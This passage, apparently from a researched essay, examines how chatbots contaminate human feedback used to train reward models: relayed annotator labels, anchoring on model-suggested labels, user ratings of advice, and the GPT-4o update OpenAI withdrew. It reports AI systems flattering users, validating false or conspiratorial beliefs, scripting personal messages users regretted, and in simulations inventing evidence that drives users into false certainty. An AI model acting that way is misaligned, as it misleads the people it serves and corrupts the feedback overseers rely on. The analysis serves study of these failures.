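With p = 0.55 and q = 0.10, the chatbot would need to supply 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%, of the labels. If 80% of people preferred A, it would need to supply about 43%. A small minority of annotators who submit the chatbot's answers can therefore hide a slight preference, though strong preferences are fairly safe.

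The 11% and the 33–46% from Mechanical Turk don't together show that reward models have learned many reversed preferences. The 33–46% comes from a different task, and the example assumes a chatbot that picks A only 10% of the time. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on real preference data, GPT-4's labels correlated more closely with people's than two experts' labels did with each other. A chatbot with labels that close to people's would match their choices on most pairs and reverse only some of the rest.

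The pattern of those reversals also matters, because a reward model learns what preferred answers have in common and uses that to score answers it has never seen. Scattered disagreements between the chatbot and people act much like noise, but if the chatbot consistently picks answers with, for example, a more cautious tone than people would pick, the reward model will learn to give cautious answers higher scores.

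No study has measured how much relayed labels damage the reward models that companies use to train the chatbots they release. The closest evidence concerns bad labels in general. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data, which reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A modest number of unreliable people can evidently change the human values a dataset appears to reflect. But this filter catches people who contradict themselves, so it may miss someone who consistently defers to the same chatbot.

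Labels that workers copy from a chatbot might even help on questions with a correct answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with language models produced better preference data than people alone, particularly on objective tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a model with tools can check the answer. But that developer built the process around the model, and a developer who doesn't know that workers are using a chatbot can't restrict it to the questions it is good at.

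A developer could measure the damage. When a supplier dismisses someone for submitting a chatbot's answers, it should still have a record of that person's labels. The developer could train one reward model with those labels and another without them, then compare both with new human judgements.

### Why agreement between workers is a poor check

A preference has no correct answer to check against, so companies often check whether annotators agree with each other. OpenAI selected annotators with a high agreement rate (76%), according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), while Anthropic's researchers saw 63% among theirs. High agreement normally suggests that annotators understood the task and paid attention, but it may also mean that they asked the same chatbot.

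In the same close call, where 55% of people prefer A, two honest annotators agree only 50.5% of the time because their tastes differ. Two annotators who each ask a chatbot that picks B 90% of the time agree 82% of the time. If everyone did this, the data would look far more reliable but would contain no human preferences.

When only some annotators relay a chatbot's answers, checking how often annotators agree can penalise the honest ones. If a third of the labels are relayed, an annotator who relays answers agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 58% of the time, while an honest annotator agrees 49% of the time. A company that dropped the annotators who agreed least with their colleagues would therefore drop the honest ones first. On this pair, relayers agree with colleagues more often than honest annotators do once more than 11% of labels are relayed. The reward model's ranking reverses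 at the same point, because both changes happen when the majority of labels switches to B.

### Scoring workers without an answer key

Peer prediction methods judge people's answers when nobody knows the right one. The basic idea is to score each person on how well their answers predict other people's. The simple versions fail when people submit a chatbot's answers, because those answers predict each other very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues address this by rewarding only the agreement that a chatbot can't account for.

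The developer first asks a chatbot to label some of the same questions and sorts them by its answer. Within each group, the method checks how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same question, then subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different one. For a choice between A and B, a worker's score is the average over the groups of

Pr(same answer on the same question) − Pr(same answer on different questions)

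Suppose that, among the questions on which the developer's chatbot picked A, 80% of people also prefer A on half and only 20% do on the other half. Two honest workers agree 68% of the time when they answer the same question (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time when they answer different questions drawn from the group. Each worker's score is the difference, 0.18.

Two workers who relay the chatbot's answers both say A every time. They agree 100% of the time on the same questions, so they would do very well on an ordinary agreement check. But they also match 100% of the time on different questions, and subtracting the second rate from the first gives them a score of zero. A relayer paired with an honest colleague also scores zero (50% minus 50%). The relayer's answers carry no information about which of these questions people see differently, which is what the developer was paying to learn.

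The method requires at least two people to answer each question, so a company that buys one label per comparison can't use it. The developer's chatbot must also resemble the one the workers use. Ideally, once the developer's chatbot's answer is known, one worker's relayed answer would give no further information about another's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it generally fails, since even separate runs of the same model stay correlated.

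A weaker condition did hold when the developer and the workers used the same model. After allowing for the chatbot's answers, two people's honest judgements still had more in common than a relayed answer had with an honest one or with another relayed one. That is enough to catch workers who copy all their answers, and those who copy some and do the rest honestly. A developer who doesn't know which model the workers use can calculate the score with several candidate models and use the lowest result.

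Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated cheating. They took 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each labelled by four people, and replaced up to a fifth of the labellers with ones who relayed GPT-4's choices. They added other simulated labellers who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then calculated the probability that each method would score a real labeller above a simulated cheat, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Their method averaged 0.85, while scoring labellers by plain agreement averaged 0.65 and fell to 0.40 or below in the worst tenth of trials.

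This is a good result for a method that needs no correct answers, but it wouldn't justify dismissing anyone. Some real labellers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had hard questions or were cheating in the original data. When only a few people relay answers, or each uses a different model, older statistical methods can work better, since those people's answers differ from most workers' answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the corrupted labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much harm the cheats would have done or how much of it the method would prevent.

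The experiment used GPT-4 and weaker models, and better models could make the method less useful. The method relies on annotators having judgements in common that the chatbot lacks. If a chatbot predicted everything that annotators agree on, honest annotators would score zero too.

It also can't reliably catch someone who forms an opinion first and then combines it with the chatbot's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues set this case aside as too elaborate for most people who want to save effort. It is more plausible when the chatbot's answer is already on the screen, as when a company has a model propose each label and asks a person to check it.

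## Annotators who review a model's suggested labels

In pre-annotation, a model proposes each label and a person checks it. Unlike a contractor who secretly asks a chatbot, the annotator is following instructions, and the developer knows that a model was involved. The developer pays for the person's judgement as a safeguard. But the person judges only after seeing the model's answer, and people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

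### An experiment with three kinds of suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly annotators anchor on a model's suggestions. They recruited 410 crowd workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Most workers read excerpts from small-group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, held in New York in 2022, and ticked any of 20 themes that applied to each excerpt, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". The themes can be interpreted in many ways, and agreement among the workers in a preliminary test was low to moderate.

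Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as the same text with a note that it came from AI, or as highlights on the answer boxes. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

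The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference.

In the New York experiment, workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community they were reading about. They did about as well as the control group on test questions hidden in the task. But the researchers built those questions from excerpts on which nearly everyone agreed, and suggestions can sway people most on excerpts where there is less agreement.

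The labels themselves changed a lot. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the five workers also chose, by how many of them had to agree.

| | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw no suggestions | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect, with 65% of them winning a majority. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Those workers rated the suggestions about as helpful as other workers did, and all three formats fell within the 81–87% range. Some workers in the other groups probably guessed the source anyway. Highlighting the answer boxes produced the most unanimous votes.

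The theme "Basing decisions on data" applied to people who had considered research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. Unaided workers found it in four excerpts, which made it the least common personal motive. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found it in 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department planning its next campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

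### How a majority vote magnifies a nudge

Developers often collect several labels for the same item and take the majority, because mistakes that people make independently tend to cancel out. When all the annotators see the same suggestion, it pushes them in the same direction, so its effect doesn't cancel out.

Suppose 40% of annotators would choose a theme unaided. The chance that at least three out of five choose it is

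10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

Now suppose a model suggests the theme, 30% of annotators accept the suggestion outright, and the rest judge as before. The share of annotators who choose the theme rises by 18 percentage points, to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, and the chance that a majority chooses it rises by 33 points, to 65%.

The table shows the same calculation for themes that are more or less popular to begin with.

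| Would choose it unaided | Choose it after the suggestion | Chance of a majority, unaided | Chance of a majority, after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 20% | 44% | 6% | 39% |
| 40% | 58% | 32% | 65% |
| 60% | 72% | 68% | 86% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 98% |

Majority voting increases a suggested label's effect when annotators are fairly divided and reduces it when nearly all of them already agree. Adding annotators makes the effect even larger in the divided cases. With 25 annotators instead of five, the theme that 40% would choose unaided wins a majority 15% of the time without the suggestion and 79% of the time with it.

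The New York results imply that suggestions influenced annotators more than in this example. If every suggested theme were equally appealing, annotators would have to accept between 42% and 51% of suggestions outright to raise the share with a majority from 40% to 81–87%. This estimate is rough because some themes fit their excerpts much better than others. It also doesn't separate people who clicked without thinking from people whom the suggestion persuaded.

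### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Researchers often use majority labels as an answer key for testing models. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 and Llama with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that appear in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 across the 20 themes when scored against the unaided workers' labels, where 1 is a perfect score. It averaged 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen Llama's suggestions. The models' own labels were the same in both comparisons. On a theme about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The lower score would discourage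 most people from using it.

Using a different model for the suggestions might not solve this. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, well above either model's score against unaided people. The two models seem to interpret some themes similarly, so an answer key that GPT-4 had influenced would probably inflate Llama's score too.

The suggestions may still have been right. A worker with 20 themes to consider can easily miss one and recognise it when a model suggests it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes a multilingual dataset about what a text reveals of its speaker, reports that a model identified a label annotators had overlooked, "vegetarian", for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so their experiment can't separate useful reminders from undue influence.

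The higher F1 scores would be misleading even if every suggestion were a useful reminder. The suggestions reminded workers only of the themes that GPT-4 had found, so the review corrected the workers' oversights far more often than the model's.

### Tasks with checkable answers

When a label has a right answer, researchers can test whether a model's suggestions make people more accurate or only more likely to agree with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes.

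Annotators can therefore rely too much on a model's suggestions even when the right number is in the table. How much they do so also depends on how much work a disagreement creates, which developers can change more easily than they can change annotators' attitudes.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of all the sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 it was least confident about. The majority verdict of unaided people was correct for 71.3% of those 280.

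The researchers showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. People who saw both its reasoning and its verdict did better than unaided people when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. When people saw only its search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, their individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in cases where the fact-checker had reached the right verdict. In cases where it had reached the wrong one, they scored 64.0%, which was not significantly different from the 61.5% scored by unaided people.

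Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger as raters being "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation. Raters who see only the evidence have to reach their own verdict. When the AI judged the cases it was confident about and people shown the evidence judged the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, higher than the AI's alone.

After the pool of raters had gained more practice, however, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters. A company that tests an assistant on new annotators may therefore be wrong about how it affects experienced ones.

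### What the Skywork results measure

The best evidence that assistance can improve a reward model comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The developer, Skywork AI, started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then added preference data that people had checked in one of three ways. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose by 1.1 points when they also saw a model's notes on the task and on what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 points when they could also consult search engines and chatbots.

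The people were evidently doing more than approving a model's choices. In a separate comparison, filtering the data with human annotators raised the average by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.1 for filtering with language models alone. Under the protocol, annotators could consult a chatbot but not rely on it entirely, and they had to make the final judgement themselves.

However, these scores mostly don't measure agreement with ordinary people's tastes. Two of the seven benchmarks in the main evaluation test whether a reward model prefers a verifiably correct answer. Another takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. Only one consists of votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site. The comparison of annotation methods gives only an average, so the 3.2 points could come largely from mathematics, code and factual questions.

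The finished model predicted 77.3% of those user votes, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models. But it had also trained on 26 million preference pairs, most of which were filtered automatically with no human review, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of helping annotators.

Skywork AI also compared annotation methods on objective and subjective questions. Unaided people matched its reference labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. A method combining people and models matched 93% and 84%. The higher match on subjective questions may not mean better labels, because the reference labels came from people who could use the same kinds of AI tools, which put unaided people at a disadvantage. The combined method also drew on similar examples from the reference set.

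The reference set contained relatively few hard matters of taste, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. About three quarters of the data that Skywork AI classified was objective. Skywork AI's results are a good reason to give annotators tools for checking code, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a model should suggest which of two condolence messages is kinder.

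### What unaided labels measure

Even without suggestions, an annotator may not have a settled opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another annotator gave a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm rating of 100, but gave a reworded version of the same request 0.

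These are extreme cases. Annotators' harmfulness ratings were mostly fairly stable when prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Of the pairs of ratings, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this analysis. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect if that annotator's ratings were grouped at random.

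A high score on this measure might mean that someone answers erratically, or that they distinguish carefully between, say, a history question about child labour and a request for help with abusing a child. Someone who rates everything on the subject as very harmful would look more consistent. That could partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

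The reversals came from simulated votes by five annotators at a time. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts were probably so close that almost any change of voters could reverse them. The evidence that labels can be unstable is therefore stronger than the evidence that keeping only the more consistent annotators recovers people's real values.

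Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice has been switched. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when it was presented as their choice.

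Participants could no longer see both answers side by side, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, either by objecting to at least one or by describing the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants may have had a preference but trusted the page. Still, someone who doesn't object when a page reverses their choice seems unlikely to strongly resist a suggestion shown before they choose.

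The right baseline for judging whether assistance has corrupted labels depends on what the labels are for. For a factual claim, the baseline is the truth, so assistance that brings annotators closer to it improves the labels, however much it changes their answers. Labels used to test the model have to be independent of it, even if that makes them noisier. For a preference, the best baseline is a judgement the same person would give again on another day and with different wording, but for many prompts no such judgement exists.

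Suggested labels are more of a concern when annotators' preferences are unstable, because those preferences are the easiest to change. Without a suggestion, annotators with no real opinion give scattered answers, from which the developer can infer that people don't much care or can't decide. The scatter isn't always even, since wording can push people one way. With a suggestion on the screen, many of these annotators will give the model's answer, and the developer will see a consensus.

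Training on such labels could harm a reward model more than one would expect from the number of labels changed. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing the clearest choices left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the closest calls nearly destroyed it. This is a worst case for pre-annotation, because the suggested label would match the annotator's own choice on many close calls. Smaller amounts of damage would be hard to spot, since reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

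Schroeder and colleagues studied themes rather than preferences, so nobody has yet measured how strongly people anchor when a model suggests which of two answers is better. A developer could measure this by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of comparisons and comparing those labels with the rest.

As a safeguard, *WhoSaidIt* has annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's. The developer can then keep the first label for testing models and let annotators correct their oversights in a second label after seeing the model's. This gives up much of the time that pre-annotation is meant to save, but in the New York experiment pre-annotation saved no time.

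## Users who follow a chatbot's advice and then rate it

The most literal way to act on a chatbot's instructions is to say aloud whatever it tells you to. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had people do this in a laboratory at the London School of Economics. They called a person whose words come from a computer program an echoborg.

### A chatbot's words from a person's mouth

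The idea goes back to the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people repeat words that someone else was supplying. Milgram spoke through 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. Corti and Gillespie used a chatbot to supply the words instead. A graduate student wearing a hidden earpiece sat facing the participant. In the next room, a researcher typed the participant's words into the chatbot and read its replies into a microphone, and the student repeated them. A reply usually took four to six seconds.

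In one experiment, researchers told 41 people they would talk to another participant for ten minutes, and didn't mention computers. Twenty met the student. The other 21 also spoke aloud, but read the replies on a screen. Afterwards, 14 of those 21 said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the student.

People who met the student in person gave their partner about the same score for being human-like as people who talked through a screen (2.7 and 3.0 out of 10), and they felt less comfortable. Fifteen of the 20 people who met the student suspected that the student was acting or following a script. Some guessed that the study was about shyness, or about talking to people with a disability such as autism.

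In another experiment, the researchers told participants that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a real chatbot. Of the 28 people who met the speaker, 22 thought she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who used a screen.

The speaker mattered much less when people could compare a chatbot with a person. When participants questioned both and had to pick out the human, all 21 who used text succeeded, as did 18 of the 20 who heard the replies from two speakers.

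These experiments were small and used chatbots from 2015, which were very poor at conversation, so the numbers wouldn't apply to current ones. They are still useful because they show that people noticed something wrong with the words and attributed them to the person speaking anyway. A developer who treats text as human because it has a person's name on it makes the same assumption, and text from current chatbots gives far fewer reasons to doubt it.

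### Users who ask for a script

Some people now choose a similar arrangement in their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude models classified and summarised the conversations to protect privacy.

The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for this to happen. It covers three kinds:

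- reality distortion, as when the chatbot confirms that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them
- value judgement distortion, as when a user lets the chatbot decide whether they are a good person
- action distortion, as when a user has the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages for them

The table combines rates from the paper with more detailed ones from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

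| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's chart) had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

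Complete scripts were the most common form of action distortion potential. In one group of conversations, Claude supplied romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users appeared to send each message with little or no change, then return for the next. They acted much like echoborgs working by text message, except that they had asked for the scripts themselves. The recipients presumably did not know that Claude had written the messages.

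It sometimes went badly. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 conversations in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (A model wrote the summaries these phrases come from, so they may not be the users' exact words.)

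The 0.018% in the table is about 270 conversations, or roughly 2% of the 13,172 with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. The true number is probably higher, because the study could count only people who showed regret in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message, loses a friend and never mentions it to Claude isn't counted.

The estimates of potential are less certain. In a check on 50 conversations, the classifier's severity rating matched a person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Mild cases are at least twice as common as moderate ones, so rating even a small share of them one level too high would noticeably inflate the moderate rates.

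If a user sends a message that Claude wrote, anyone who collected it would record it as the user's own writing, which would contaminate their data. Private messages seldom end up in a web corpus, though, unlike the chatbot messages that some users publish. The user's rating of Claude's help is a more direct route into training.

### How users rated these conversations

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which also send the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for it.

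Users' ratings were substantially lower when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. Ratings stayed above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief, often because the user still believed it.

Anthropic describes the low ratings for regretted actions as a reversal, in which users like the exchange at the time but rate it poorly after acting on it. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Regret was one of the signs used to classify these conversations, so the study partly selected them because the user was unhappy. It also didn't follow the same people from approval to regret. The paper reports low ratings after distorted value judgements too, but the researchers had found no confirmed examples of these to test the classifier on.

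Conversations with distortion potential may also have received high ratings partly because of when they took place. They became more common over the period, particularly after May 2025, and ratings of all conversations rose too. The average thumbs-up rate was about 83% from June to October 2025, three points above the average for the whole period. Conversations with distortion potential would therefore have scored somewhat above the overall average even if users liked them no more than other conversations. The researchers found the same pattern across subject areas, but comparing ratings within each month would be more convincing.

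A thumbs-up also contains less information than a preference label because the user has usually seen only one answer and may not know that a less obliging one was possible. Still, Sharma and colleagues point out that if users noticed and disliked this kind of help, their ratings should reflect it, but the ratings don't.

### Why early ratings can reward bad advice

A user can rate advice as soon as it appears, before following it. The rating then records how good the advice looked, so a reward model or other training signal built on it doesn't reflect what happened next.

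Suppose a user asks what to say to their partner after an argument. The chatbot can write the whole message or first ask what the user wants to get across. The approval rates below are invented.

| | Approval on reading the answer | Approval once the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole message | 90% | 60% |
| Asks a question first | 75% | 80% |

If a share d of ratings arrive after the outcome is known, the average approval is

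whole message: 0.90(1 − d) + 0.60d

question first: 0.75(1 − d) + 0.80d

The whole message scores higher whenever d, the share of ratings that come late, is below 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%. If 5% of ratings come late, the whole message scores 89% and the question scores 75%. Training on those ratings makes the chatbot more likely to write the message straight away, even though users who know how things turned out would have preferred the question.

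Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the early ones all err in the same direction. Better records of who produced the data don't help either, because these ratings are the honest opinions of real users who gave them too soon. (Paid annotators are no better placed, since they usually judge advice that they will never have to follow.)

The effect occurs only when advice looks better than it turns out to be. If advice fails immediately and visibly, as when a suggested command produces an error message, an early rating is reliable. Early ratings of personal advice are less reliable because a suggested message can read well and still be wrong for the person who sends it.

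### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case from a product in wide use is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, then used by about 500 million people each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

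OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

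OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It thought they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user makes sycophancy worse in some cases. It didn't report how the model behaved when trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from that signal.

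Users' approval also helped the update pass testing. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and the results were positive on measures that included their ratings. Its automated tests generally looked good too, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' feedback over the testers', which it later described as "the wrong call".

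A test based on user ratings was unlikely to catch this flaw, because the same kind of ratings had helped cause it. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar problem when they graded GPT-4 against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

In 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. None of this meant giving up thumbs ratings. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to revise its use of feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its methods may have changed since.

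The case shows that a developer trained a model on users' ratings and that the model was too agreeable. It doesn't show how many people followed the model's advice, or how many regretted it.

### Ratings as one signal among several

One objection is that no developer trains a chatbot on thumbs ratings alone. OpenAI's other reward signals included correctness, safety and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI also had a good reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

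Other signals help only if they carry enough weight. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable answer 0.05 lower than a franker one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.15 higher. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the agreeable answer wins when

0.15w > 0.05(1 − w)

which means when w is above 25%. With these invented numbers, the thumbs signal does little harm at a weight of 20% and reverses the ranking at 30%. This fits OpenAI's explanation, in which several additions weakened a main signal that had been sufficient until then.

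Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model made for training Claude would favour disempowering answers. With a model's help, they wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the reward model to pick the best answer from increasingly large samples of those 32. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the samples grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model favoured such answers and fallen if it penalised them.

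This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore didn't show the preference that appeared in users' ratings, but it also did little to correct the problem. The result is somewhat uncertain because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

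Direct tests for sycophancy, like those OpenAI promised, are another safeguard, but they can miss how users perceive a model's answers. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed researchers' methods and found that none explicitly measured this perception. A model could therefore pass such a test and still seem flattering to users, or fail it with answers they would consider merely polite.

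### Asking users again later

The toy calculation suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask people for a rating after they have acted on the advice. Sharma and colleagues think similar ideas are worth investigating, including training on long-term outcomes for users instead of immediate satisfaction, and having chatbots check in with users from time to time.

To judge whether a chatbot's advice helped, a developer would learn more by asking users how things turned out than by counting how many followed it. In a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but the researchers found no lasting benefit to their well-being. People do have some resistance to bad advice, however. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which few people adopted moral advice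 that came with a poor justification.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also ran a trial that shows what slower feedback might involve. They had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and surveyed them after every session. The model had access to earlier conversations for some participants, to their questionnaire answers for others, and to no personal information for the rest.

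Repeated use affected people's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them more than personalisation did. This complicates asking people to rate advice later, because their ratings would partly reflect how used to the chatbot they had become. To account for this, the developer could compare people who had used the chatbot for equally long but received different kinds of advice. The developer would also have to work out which of perhaps fifty answers led to the outcome, and allow for the people who never reply.

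Later ratings would help least with users who come to believe something false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who starts undecided about a claim in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. Each true piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, so it shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 for a user who trusts the chatbot. Twelve more pieces on one side than the other are enough to make this user 99% sure, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

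With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the wrong answer within 100 rounds. With a chatbot that always chose or invented evidence for whatever the user had just said, this happened about half the time. Even when limited to true facts, a flattering chatbot led to this more often than an impartial one, because it could pick facts that supported what the user had said. Warning the user that the chatbot might flatter them reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

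These were simulations, and real people can also talk to a friend or look something up. But the pattern resembles the Claude.ai conversations in which users acted on false beliefs, kept believing them and still gave a thumbs-up. Signs of this were more than twice as common as signs of regretted actions, although unreported regret would narrow the difference. These users would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later, so someone would have to check what the chatbot told them to find the error.

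## The word "delve" in human speech and writing after ChatGPT

A chatbot's vocabulary can spread even to people who never follow its advice. The best-studied example is "delve". In 2020, "delves" appeared about once in every five million words of the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. By early 2024, it was nearly 70 times as common (Juzek and Ward, 2024, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*). Most of the rise probably came from scientists who had ChatGPT write or edit their abstracts. But people also began to say the word more often in unscripted conversation, where they couldn't paste in a chatbot's text. The word later became less common in both abstracts and conversation.

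### Why models overused the word

Juzek and Ward found little sign that models learned to overuse words like "delve" from the web text they were trained on. They studied 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and all were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and preprint abstracts than in abstracts that ChatGPT wrote. A collection of regional Englishes didn't support the popular theory that "delve" is common in the English of Nigeria and other countries where developers hire annotators. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is too few to show much about such a rare word.

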